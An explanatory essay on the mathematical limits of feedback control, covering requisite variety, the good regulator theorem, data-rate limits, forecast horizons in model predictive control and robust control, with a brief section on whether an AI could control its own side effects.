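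When the test began, steam built up and the automatic controller inserted all three banks of rods available to it at full speed. The rods had too little effect and moved too slowly, and the power rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity. Stein estimates from the final surge that the reactor had an unstable pole of 1.5 to 2 radians per second, equivalent to that of a ten-foot stick, which is easy to balance. By this account, the controller responded correctly, but its rods could no longer bring the reactor back under control. Stein argues that the automatic shutdown would have saved the plant if the operators had left it on.

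Stein calls this a very simplified interpretation, based on a seminar about the accident. It leaves out a flaw that later investigations emphasised. The rods had graphite sections that could briefly strengthen the reaction as they entered the core. This flaw supports the general point, because no controller can rely on an actuator that initially has the opposite of its intended effect.

### What greater intelligence can change

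Bode's original result and the stick-balancing proof both assume a linear controller with fixed rules, so they might seem not to apply to an AI system that learns or switches between strategies.

In theory, a cleverer algorithm can escape at least one classical limit. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, studied controllers that must work for any delay between zero and some maximum, without knowing its length. They proved that a fixed linear controller cannot tolerate an arbitrarily large maximum if the system has an unstable pole other than zero. For a single real unstable pole p, *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) gives the limit as 2 ÷ p, or 0.2 seconds for the 10 cm stick. But Middleton and Miller note that linear controllers whose rules vary over time can tolerate an uncertain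 delay of any length.

Other limits apply to every causal controller, meaning one that uses only information it has already received. Fang and Zhu (2019) show in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control* that the unpredictability of the next disturbance, given all the earlier ones, sets a minimum for the remaining error. This holds for any causal controller and any causal system, including a neural network. The controller cannot cancel the new part of a disturbance because it can respond only to what has already happened. If the unpredictable part of each disturbance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the typical (root-mean-square) error cannot be less than 1 unit.

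Instability makes this worse. Fang and Zhu's *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) gives a lower bound on the combined push of the disturbance and the controller on a linear system, for any causal controller that keeps the system stable. If deviations would double at every step without control, the combined push must be at least twice the unpredictable part of the disturbance.

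Better forecasts can lower these limits. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, extend Bode's integral to any causal controller of a linear system under statistically steady conditions. They then give the controller some advance information about the disturbance, like that of a cyclist who sees a bump before reaching it. Each bit per time step lowers the average of log₂ S by at most 1, so one bit per step can at best halve the geometric average of the sensitivity over frequencies. (A related result, the data-rate theorem, gives the rate of information a controller needs just to keep an unstable system from running away.) A more intelligent controller may forecast better from the same sensors, but it is still limited to the information they pick up.

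Having to learn an unknown system from data also limits a controller's performance. In *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive a lower bound on the average performance lost when a controller is designed from a fixed set of noisy data instead of exact knowledge of the system. A method can lose less than the bound on some systems only by losing more than it on others.

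They illustrate the idea by estimating a number between −1 and 1 from one noisy reading. Always guessing zero is perfect if the number is zero and poor if it is near either end. Averaged over the whole range, the squared error is 0.33 for guessing zero, 0.50 for trusting the reading alone, and 0.196 for a Bayesian estimate that combines the reading with the known range. The lower bound is 0.186, but no method reaches it because the Bayesian estimate has the smallest possible average error. Even unlimited intelligence could not improve on 0.196 without more data or knowledge of which numbers were more likely. They also find that Bayesian methods come close to the bound in the control problems they test.

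A more capable controller can still gain something within these limits. It can use information about which disturbances are common to put the unavoidable amplification at frequencies where disturbances are rare. It can also shorten the delay by computing faster. But more computation lengthens the delay, and an extra tenth of a second raises the least possible amplification for the 1 m stick by 37%.

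Changing the system often helps more. A longer stick or a stable airframe lowers p, while a stiffer fuselage or faster computers raise the available bandwidth. Stronger actuators widen the range of deviations from which a controller can recover. Greater intelligence could help find such changes, but someone still has to build them. Designers can also avoid unstable systems that nobody needs. When Stein gave the lecture in 1989, designers at Boeing said they were unlikely to build an unstable airliner unless it was supersonic.

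## How much a controller must know and be able to do

Even a fast controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it meets. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) derived a requirement of this kind from a simple game. One player, the disturbance, picks a row in a table of letters. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome, and the regulator tries to produce as few different letters as possible.

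One of Ashby's tables has nine rows and three columns, and no letter appears twice in the same column. The regulator can get the letter k in each of the first three rows by using a different column for each. In the fourth row it has to reuse a column, and that column has no second k, so the outcome must be a different letter. The nine rows therefore produce at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes, whichever columns the regulator chooses.

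The same reasoning applies to 100 disturbances if no single response gives the same outcome for any two of them.

| Responses available | Fewest possible outcomes | The same in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "variety can destroy variety". Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

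A second version takes account of how often each disturbance occurs. It uses entropy, written H, which is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which possibility has occurred. If the regulator always gives the same response to the same disturbance, then

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

This assumes that, once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Suppose one of the 100 disturbances occurs 90% of the time and the other 99 share the rest equally. The entropy of the disturbances is then 1.1 bits instead of 6.6. A perfect regulator still needs all 100 responses, but it seldom uses most of them.

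### When the law applies

One response often works against many disturbances. In Ashby's example, a tortoise's shell protects it from both bites and blows. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that a bacterium copes with a complex environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Ashby's book allows for such cases with a weaker bound on the number of different outcomes. If each response gives the same outcome for k disturbances at a time, the minimum number of outcomes is divided by k. With 100 disturbances, 10 responses and k = 10, the minimum falls from 10 to 1, so the regulator may be able to produce the same outcome every time.

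Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to miss options. Ashby would have accepted part of this, because he wrote that the law does not depend on experiment. The law is a theorem about tables, and its practical importance depends on which table describes the situation.

The law is most informative when the quantities are large. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers bring in reports, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits per letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of the enemy's ten million. The general can dictate 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. If every manoeuvre needs its own response, the general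 cannot respond to them all, however good the orders are.

Ashby's regulator also has an advantage over a feedback controller because it detects each disturbance before it acts. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates the difference with a cow. The cow's brain increases heat production if the blood cools, but nerves in the skin usually detect cold air first. When an icy draught hits the animal, its brain temperature rises without falling beforehand. A regulator that waits for an error must leave some variation in the outcome, which is consistent with the minimum error that Fang and Zhu derived for causal controllers.

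### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Conant and Ashby's paper is best known for its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Its theorem concerns a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds to the state, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

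To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and these lead to different outcomes. Using the response with the more common outcome slightly more often would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The regulator can drop all but one of them without loss, which leaves a fixed rule from states to responses.

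Conant and Ashby call such a rule a model of the system, though most people mean much more by the word. The rule can be a simple list of what to do in each state, with no ability to predict anything. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response counts as a model. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success. If a heater brings a room to exactly 50 degrees every day, the outcome has zero entropy, even if that is the wrong temperature. The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby accept that others may do equally well without being models, but consider them unnecessarily complex.

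Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit earlier blog posts by Baez and Wentworth with noticing that the original theorem falls short of its title. They prove a result that covers every good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. In their setting, an agent and its environment each have a state that changes in deterministic steps. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the two never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief about the environment.

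For example, if a thermostat's heater is on only while the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change consistently with what the agent does and senses.

A controller's model may be trivial. A doorstop regulates the position of a door, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. At the other extreme, a detective updates beliefs by ruling out suspects one by one. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model.

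An agent that can pursue many different goals has a greater need for a predictive model of its environment, or world model. Virgo and colleagues point to work by Richens and others on extracting such models from agents trained on multiple tasks. To see why this should be possible, suppose a delivery robot can choose as its goal either to find a certain door open on at least seven of its next ten visits or to find it open on fewer than seven. If it reliably chooses the likelier goal, its choice shows which result it expects. By varying the threshold, an observer can work out the probability the robot acts on. A robot that chooses well for every door and every action has the equivalent of a predictive model, even if no engineer gave it one. But the model only needs to predict as far ahead as the robot's goals extend.

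### What a bit of information is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, set a limit on how much observation can help. It applies to a single action:

uncertainty removed with feedback ≤ most that open-loop control can remove + information gathered

All three quantities are in bits. The information gathered is the mutual information between the controller and the system, which is how much knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other.

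Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller cannot make the switch's position more certain. With a perfect sensor, it gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies only 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up off 90% of the time, and the uncertainty falls by the same amount.

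If the controller also had a button that turned the switch off whatever its position, it would not need to look at the switch. The open-loop term in the formula covers actions like this, which force many states into one. The longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains that this term must be the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution, because looking first changes the probabilities and an open-loop action may work better on the new ones.

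*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the extension of this result to many steps as very weak. Adding up the information gathered at each step does not give a limit that holds for every strategy, because a controller can also use its earlier measurements. The bound also counts all bits equally, even though irrelevant bits don't help the controller.

### The data-rate theorem

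A controller can keep correcting an unstable system if new information reduces its uncertainty faster than the instability increases it. Suppose a controller knows a deviation only to within an interval 1 unit wide, and deviations grow by a factor of 1.9 per step, as they do near the fixed point of the logistic map. After one step the interval is 1.9 units wide. If the controller then receives one bit identifying which half contains the deviation, the interval shrinks to 0.95. With one such bit per step, the uncertainty keeps shrinking, and the controller can correct the deviation more and more precisely.

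In general, R bits divide the interval into 2^R parts, so 2^R must be greater than 1.9, and R must be greater than log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93 bits per step. The rate can be below one bit because the sensor can occasionally skip a message. If each message is one bit, the sensor can skip one step in every 14, but not one in every 13.

A linear system may have several unstable motions, with growth factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on, all greater than 1 in size. The data-rate theorem gives the total requirement:

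R > log₂|λ₁| + log₂|λ₂| + …

Motions that die out by themselves add nothing to the sum. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Discrete-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2023) connects the same sum to Bode's integral.

Controllers often need little information. In the pinball game, errors grow fivefold with each bounce, so the player needs about 2.3 bits per bounce. The X-29's unstable pole of 6 radians per second corresponds to 6 ÷ ln 2, or about 8.7 bits per second, although its computers took 80 samples a second. Balancing a stick with an effective length of 10 cm takes about 14 bits per second. Human vision supplies far more than that, so the stick is hard to balance because of the delay in a person's reactions. But the requirements of separate unstable motions add up, so a system with a million of them, each doubling at every step, would need a million bits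 per step.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes the basic theorem as a result about noise-free linear systems with error-free communication channels. Other researchers have extended it to noisy systems. In nonlinear systems, the growth factors at an equilibrium give the communication rate needed to hold the system there, but keeping it within a larger region is a different problem. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) warns that a formula based on average divergence rates does not necessarily give the threshold for a nonlinear system. It adds that a machine can remain predictable after a fault while following the wrong path.

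The classical theorem also assumes that the sensor measures the state perfectly and that only the link to the controller is limited. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar minimum applies to the sensor. Its readings must supply information about the unstable motions at least as fast as those motions expand. If they don't, no algorithm can keep the typical size of the deviations bounded. When the remaining uncertainty does not follow a bell curve, exceeding the minimum may not be enough, because the paper's guarantee of success then requires an extra margin.

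### Can an AI control its own side effects?

Some writers on AI safety argue that no AI could control more than a small part of its effects on the world, because its surroundings are far more complex than it is and can amplify its actions and feed them back. Any model simple enough for the AI to use must also leave out details, some of which may matter later. These writers conclude that engineers cannot make an advanced AI safe in the long run, since even a well-meaning one would face this limit.

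The first part of this argument is correct. An AI is a small part of the world, so it cannot determine every detail of what follows from its actions. Ashby similarly concluded that an ecologist or economist with a fixed capacity can regulate only a fraction of a very large system and has to choose which fraction. To show that this limit matters, the argument must also establish that the uncontrolled effects bear on something people care about and that different effects need different responses. The effects must also persist or grow, and do their harm before anyone can detect and correct them.

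Critics reply that goals are usually coarse. Suppose there are about a million possible disturbances (20 bits) and the regulator has about a thousand responses (10 bits). The regulator cannot force a single outcome, but if about a thousand outcomes are acceptable, the law of requisite variety no longer rules out success. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies an information-based theory of control to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall. Drag is a single quantity, so the controller need not control every eddy. This reply holds only if the goal leaves most details free.

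Regularities also reduce the variety a controller must handle. Twenty on-off alarms have 20 bits of variety if any combination can occur, but only 10 if they always go off in the same pairs. Ashby called such a regularity a constraint, and thought that finding one was the only hope for a regulator that could neither lower its standards nor increase its capacity. Finding constraints is one way greater intelligence could improve control without new sensors or actuators. But the constraints have to last, even after the AI has begun to change the world around it.

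A regulator can also simplify its surroundings. A train driver does not need to steer, because the rails remove nearly all sideways disturbances. By the data-rate theorem, damping an unstable motion reduces the information the controller needs. This approach works only if the regulator can change its surroundings without causing more problems than it solves.

The remaining reply is that a controller can delegate. Ashby wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". But in the same chapter he described a controller that only chooses the target and leaves the disturbances to an obedient regulator. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome, and choosing among three targets takes only 1.6 bits. A dictator or an AI with many capable helpers could therefore achieve far more than it could regulate personally. However,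 the helpers must understand the target and pursue it faithfully, and they can cause disturbances of their own. Ashby noted that a system with more parts usually has more variety to regulate.

These replies work better for some goals than for others. Winning a market or a war requires controlling relatively few quantities, far fewer than keeping everything people need within safe limits for centuries. The limits on control may therefore make a safe AI harder to build than a powerful one. An AI could reach its own goals while doing damage it neither intended nor controlled, so the argument about side effects gives little support to the view that chaos would keep an AI weak.

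The argument does not show that such damage is inevitable, either. Many side effects, like the noise of a cooling fan, fade without any control. A long-lived pollutant builds up, but people can measure it and stop releasing it. The laws of control are not enough to determine how many of an AI's effects would build up unnoticed until they were irreversible, because that depends on the particular technology and on who is monitoring it.

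## How far ahead a planner that keeps replanning must see

A controller has to look far enough ahead to cover its own delay, and it may have to look further if changing course quickly is expensive. A firm that learns of a rise in demand a year early can hire and train people gradually, while one that learns of it a week early has to pay for overtime and agency staff.

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, ask how much early warning is worth to a planner that gets new forecasts and can revise its decision every period. The full derivation is in their working paper, Millner and Heyen (2018). They think people often confuse an uncertain future with a need for long-range forecasts, and retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Statisticians in Arrow's unit found that its forecasts for the following month were no better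 than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

### Chasing a moving target

In the model, each period has one best position, the target θ. For a firm, this might be the output that earns the most at that period's prices. The planner starts the period at a position X, left over from the period before, and chooses a new position X′. This costs

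½(X′ − θ)² + ½α(X′ − X)²

The first term is the loss from missing the target, and the second is the cost of moving, scaled by the adjustment cost α. Because the cost of a move grows with its square, one move of 10 units costs ten times as much as ten moves of 1 unit. This assumption rewards planners who start early, so it favours long-range forecasts. Later costs are discounted by a factor β per period.

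At the end of every period, the planner receives a new forecast of the target in each future period. A forecast's accuracy depends only on its lead time, the time until the period it predicts. Millner and Heyen measure accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The precisions of successive forecasts of the same period add up, so the planner learns more about that period as it approaches.

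The best rule is a weighted average:

X′ = aX + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …

Here μₜ is the planner's current best estimate of the target t periods from now. The weights add up to 1, and those on the estimates shrink by the same factor with each period of lead time:

bₜ = (a/α)(aβ)ᵗ

The weight a is the smaller solution of αβa² − (1 + α + αβ)a + α = 0. Because the costs are quadratic, the rule depends only on the best estimates, not on how uncertain they are.

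With an adjustment cost of 3 and a discount factor of 0.95, a is 0.576. Millner and Heyen consider an adjustment cost of 3 fairly large, because the variance of the planner's positions is then less than a tenth of the target's.

| What the rule uses | Weight |
|---|---|
| Present position | 57.6% |
| Target in the current period | 19.2% |
| Target 1 period ahead | 10.5% |
| Target 2 periods ahead | 5.7% |
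| Target 3 periods ahead | 3.1% |
| Targets 4 to 9 periods ahead | 3.7% |
| Targets 10 or more periods ahead | 0.1% |

Suppose the planner and the target are both at 0, and the target will jump to 10 and stay there. The total loss, discounted to the period of the jump, depends on how early the planner learns of the jump.

| Warning | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6 |
| 1 period | 48.8 |
| 2 periods | 44.2 |
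| 3 periods | 42.7 |
| Unlimited | 42.1 |

The first period of warning brings about two thirds of the possible saving, and three periods bring 97%. But a planner must look further ahead when moving is harder. If the adjustment cost is 100, the planner gives 92% of the weight to its present position and about a quarter of the remaining 8% to estimates for ten or more periods ahead.

### Dividing a budget of accuracy

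Millner and Heyen compare lead times by giving the planner a fixed budget of precision to divide among its forecasts. The budget is hypothetical and ignores the cost of producing better forecasts. In their main case, it equals the precision of the planner's initial beliefs about the current period. The planner allocates most of it to forecasts one to four periods ahead. Even when adjustment is very costly, it allocates very little to forecasts more than ten periods ahead.

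A simpler calculation points the other way. Take a planner with no useful forecasts, and ask how much a small improvement at lead time m would be worth compared with the same improvement at lead time 1. The ratio is

(β/φ)^(m−1) × (1 − (a²β)^m) / (1 − a²β)

Here φ describes how quickly the planner's initial knowledge fades further into the future, and a smaller φ means a more uncertain long run. The last part of the formula is there because an earlier warning improves more decisions. If φ is 0.9 and the other values are as before, precision ten periods ahead is worth 2.4 times as much as precision one period ahead, and precision twenty periods ahead is worth 4.1 times as much. Whenever φ is below β, this ratio keeps growing with distance, so the planner should apparently put all its effort into predicting the distant future.

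This first-order analysis goes wrong because it values each forecast as if it were the only one. Suppose the planner's initial estimate of a future target has a precision of 1. An early forecast, also with a precision of 1, cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.5. But if later forecasts will add a precision of 9 before the event arrives, the early one reduces the final variance only from 0.100 to 0.091. Because the planner can forecast a distant event again as it gets closer, short-range forecasts can largely replace long-range ones.

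The first-order analysis is roughly right when forecasts are weak. When Millner and Heyen made the initial beliefs fifty times as precise as the whole budget, the planner shifted that budget to longer lead times. They call this case unrealistic because people's initial beliefs usually come from forecasts. That argument is reasonable for weather and climate, but less obviously so for politics, where forecasters may add little to long-run averages.

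### Where the model stops applying

In the model, a miss of a given size causes the same loss in either direction and in every state of the world. Real losses are often lopsided. For example, a flood wall a metre too low does far more harm than one a metre too high. Information about dangerous states is then worth more than the model implies. The model also treats the targets in different periods as independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. Millner and Heyen needed this assumption to separate the value of one lead time from that of the next.

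In the model, the planner also cannot influence the target. Millner and Heyen think the model suits a town adapting to climate change, but not the world as a whole deciding how much to emit, because emissions change the future climate. For the same reason, the model would not suit an AI powerful enough to change markets or politics.

Finally, the planner can always adjust later. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), an American Economic Association summary of the work, contrasts this with a farmer who cannot change crops a few months after planting and so needs a forecast for the whole season. Such one-time decisions need a separate analysis.

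### Model predictive control

Engineers have a general method for replanning that works with far more complicated systems. Model predictive control (MPC) repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state of the system.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of actions with the lowest cost over a limited number of future steps, called the horizon.
3. Carry out only the first action.
4. Move the horizon forward by one step and start again.

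The definition in *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002) describes each plan as open-loop. The controller closes the loop by measuring the result and discarding the rest of the plan. Robots and language-model agents can replan in the same way.

The method came from industry. AIChE's *Predictive Control from Practice to Theory* (2008), a talk abstract, dates its start to Shell in the late 1970s, but a table reproduced in Rawlings's *MPC* puts the first use of IDCOM, a French program, in 1973. The table comes from a 2003 survey by Qin and Badgwell, who counted 4,542 industrial applications, 1,985 of them in oil refining. Refineries suited the method because they respond slowly, which gave early computers time to calculate. They also often earn the most when they run close to a temperature or pressure limit, and MPC can plan around such limits. Engineers used MPC for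 years before they had a thorough theory of when it was stable.

Replanning at every step does not by itself make a system stable. Suppose a deviation x doubles at each step unless the controller applies a push u:

x′ = 2x + u

Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², where x is the deviation and u is the controller's push. A controller that minimizes only the current step's penalty never pushes, because pushing adds to the penalty and can't change the current deviation. The deviation then doubles at every step, however often the controller replans.

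| Steps counted | Deviation multiplied at each step by | Total cost, starting from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | unlimited |
| 2 | 1 | unlimited |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.333 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4.238 |
| 5 | 0.385 | 4.236 |
| All future steps | 0.382 | 4.236 |

With a horizon of three steps, the controller is stable and its total cost is only 2.3% above the minimum. A long enough horizon is therefore one way to ensure stability. The other is to add a terminal value (engineers say terminal cost), which estimates the future cost from the state at the end of the horizon. Here the exact figure is 4.236x², and with it a horizon of one step gives the best possible result.

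The estimate does not have to be very accurate. If the controller uses 10x² instead, more than double the right figure, its cost is 5% higher than necessary. With 2x², less than half the right figure, its cost is 18% higher, and with x² or less the deviation never shrinks. In this example, it is safer to overestimate the cost of leaving a deviation uncorrected. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2021) calculates its terminal cost from the highest costs that could arise at any step, which guarantees that deviations die out exponentially.

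Both remedies work only if the controller can influence every motion that would otherwise grow, and if each of these motions affects the costs. Otherwise, minimizing the costs would not lead the controller to correct the motion.

### The cost of a short forecast

A horizon is useful only as far as the planner's forecasts reach. Researchers measure the effect of missing forecasts by regret, which here means how much worse the planner does than one that knew the whole future from the start.

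Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, studied a controller that knows the next k disturbances exactly and nothing certain about later ones. They assumed a linear system that the controller knows perfectly, quadratic costs, and a terminal cost that covers the whole future. They proved that the regret of MPC over T steps is at most of the order of

λ^(2k) × T + 1

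where λ is a number below 1 that reflects how quickly the controlled system settles. The regret that builds up over time therefore shrinks exponentially as the forecast window grows.

Their formula gives exact figures for the doubling system if independent random disturbances with a variance of 1 hit it at every step.

| Disturbances known in advance | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| None | 4.24 |
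| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.236 |
| All | 0.224 |

Here, a controller with no forecasts incurs 19 times the loss of one with perfect foresight, but the first three forecasts provide almost all of the improvement. Each further forecast cuts the remaining excess loss, or regret, about sevenfold, so the number needed grows very slowly with the length of the task. Leaving aside effects at the start and end, the controller needs 5 forecasts to keep its total regret below 1 over a thousand steps, 8 over a million and 12 over a billion.

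Yu and colleagues also proved that, for some systems, no algorithm can do fundamentally better. The same bound for MPC holds even when an adversary chooses the disturbances, within fixed limits, to do as much harm as possible. But the controller still learns the next k disturbances in advance, which a real opponent would try to prevent.

These results support the critics of the sceptical argument, because a task can last a million times longer than its forecasts with little loss of performance. Chaos in the surroundings does little harm if the disturbances stay predictable for longer than the forecast window. For example, a controller that needs three days of weather forecasts would do almost no better with thirty. But the results depend on strong assumptions, which later work has only partly relaxed.

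*Online Optimal Control with Linear Dynamics and Predictions* (Li, Chen and Li, 2019) had already shown a similar exponential decline for a different method, which used exact forecasts of changing cost functions instead of disturbances. *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems* (2021) extended the result for MPC to linear systems whose rules change over time.

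Real forecasts also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues allowed for errors in the forecasts of disturbances and found that their effect on the regret bound shrinks exponentially with lead time, so the most distant forecasts, which are usually the worst, matter least. The best forecast window balances the extra information from looking further ahead against the extra error. In simulations reported in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025), the controller's error at each step fell exponentially with the horizon when forecasts were exact, but eventually levelled off when they were noisy.

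Errors in the model of the system are more dangerous than errors about disturbances. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis*, point out that a controller with a bad enough model may fail to stabilise the system. They extend the exponential result to nonlinear systems with limits on states and actions, but only if the forecast errors are small and the controller stays close to the best path.

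*Online Tracking with Predictions for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (Pai, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses a record of the system's past behaviour instead of a model, along with short forecasts of a moving target. Its regret also shrinks exponentially as the forecast window grows. The proof covers only nonlinear systems that become exactly linear when described with some extra variables. In one example, adding the square of a variable is enough. Many systems have no such exact description with a manageable number of variables.

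A controller can have low regret and still perform poorly. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) describes experiments in which a pursuer follows moving targets. When the targets moved along smooth paths, the pursuer's average prediction error and regret both fell over time. When a target reacted to the pursuer, the prediction error rose but the regret still fell, because the benchmark controller had much higher control costs. This result and the limits of Millner and Heyen's model are both reasons to be cautious about applying these findings to opponents.

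More accurate forecasts don't always improve control, either. *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026) gives the example of a 4% gain in average accuracy, which changes nothing if it doesn't occur at the few intersections where there is a real choice about how to set the lights. The paper recommends testing whether even perfect forecasts would improve the result before investing in better ones.

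### Dead ends and late rewards

A planner with a short horizon can fail badly when something important lies just beyond it. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and plans two seconds ahead. Its plans don't include a wall until the wall is 60 metres away, but the car needs 75 metres to stop. It hits the wall at about 13 metres per second, even if it replans a thousand times a second. It would need a horizon of at least 2.5 seconds to avoid the crash at this speed.

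A planner can do without the longer horizon if it restricts how each plan may end. The car could accept only plans that let it stop within the road it can see. If it sees as far as it would travel in two seconds, this limits its speed to 24 metres per second. The rule prevents the crash without any forecast of where the walls are, but it also slows the car on roads without walls. Engineers call the general requirement recursive feasibility, meaning that a permissible plan now must leave a permissible plan available at the next step. The bound that Lin and colleagues proved for nonlinear systems limits only the cost and does not guarantee recursive feasibility.

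A planner with a short horizon can also miss a sacrifice that pays off late. Suppose a factory earns 10 a month and could close for four months to refit, after which it would earn 15. Over a ten-month horizon, refitting earns 6 × 15 = 90 and carrying on earns 100, so the planner doesn't refit. It makes the same calculation every month, so it never does. After a thousand months it has earned 10,000, when it could have earned 14,940 by refitting at the start. Feedback cannot correct this mistake, because every month turns out as the planner expected.

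A terminal value solves the problem if it gives the planner a credit of more than 10 for owning a refitted factory at the end of the horizon. At the start the true figure is nearly 5,000, so a crude estimate will do. But even a crude estimate requires a long-run judgement that customers will keep buying the factory's products for more than two months beyond the horizon.

Such a judgement can be made without forecasting particular events. In the doubling system, the terminal cost of 4.236x² follows from the system's rules and costs alone, and it summarises an unlimited future without predicting any disturbance. Chess programs search a limited number of moves ahead and then score the positions they reach. With a good enough score, a program can make the kind of queen sacrifice that Barak and Edelman describe without searching far enough to see the eventual gain. Such scores can still be useful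 in chaotic systems because they depend on lasting regularities rather than on the details of what happens.

Good terminal values are hard to find when the rules are unknown or changing. The result for nonlinear systems requires each plan to end near the state that the best possible path would have reached by then. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this state is generally unknown, though a planner can estimate it in special cases, such as when disturbances are small. A chess program can learn to score positions from millions of finished games, but a government or an AI with a ten-year strategy has few comparable cases to learn from and will not find out for years whether it valued its position correctly. A more intelligent planner could still do better if it drew better judgements from the same few cases.

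## Controllers designed for the worst case

Replanning can make up for a short forecast, but it cannot always make up for a bad model of the system. Robust control deals with this problem by giving up the single model. The designer specifies a set of possible systems and looks for one controller that does acceptably well with all of them:

choose K to minimise the largest J(K, P) over all P in the set

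Here K is the controller, P is a possible system, and J(K, P) measures how badly that controller performs on that system. Engineers call this a min-max problem. It resembles a game in which the designer picks a controller and an opponent then picks the system on which it does worst. The designer needs to know the limits of the set of possible systems, but not how likely each system is.

Take the doubling system again, but suppose that the strength b of its actuator is uncertain:

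x′ = 2x + bu, with u = −kx

Each step multiplies the deviation by 2 − bk, so the loop is stable if bk is between 1 and 3. If b is exactly 1, k = 1.618 gives the lowest cost. If the designer knows only that b is between 0.7 and 1.3, k = 2 gives the lowest worst-case cost.

| True strength b | Total cost with k = 1.618 | Total cost with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 14.6 | 7.8 |
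| 0.6 | unlimited | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | unlimited | unlimited |

The worst-case controller's loss is 18% higher than the standard one's if the model is right, and about twice as high if the actuator is 30% stronger than expected. But within the assumed range, its loss never exceeds 7.8, while the standard controller's can reach 14.6. Outside that range it has no guarantee, though it happens to work at b = 0.6, but not at 0.5.

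### How much error a loop survives

The small-gain theorem gives a quick test of how much model error a loop can survive. Let m be the largest fractional error in the model at any frequency, and T the largest factor by which the loop amplifies measurement errors at any frequency. If the loop is stable with the assumed model, it stays stable with the real system whenever

m × T < 1

A model error acts like a push that the controller did not command. Its effect travels around the loop and returns up to T times as large, and the model error turns it into a new push up to m times that size. If m × T is below 1, each push is smaller than the last and the effect dies out.

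In the example, T is 2 when k = 2, so the loop stays stable for any error below 50%. With the standard controller, k = 1.618, T is 2.618 and the limit is 38%. The test is cautious because it sets the same limit for errors in both directions, while the standard controller would tolerate an actuator up to 85% too strong. But the test also covers errors that vary with frequency, such as a lag that the model leaves out. No fixed linear controller can bring T below 2 for this system, so none can guarantee stability for every such error of 50% or more.

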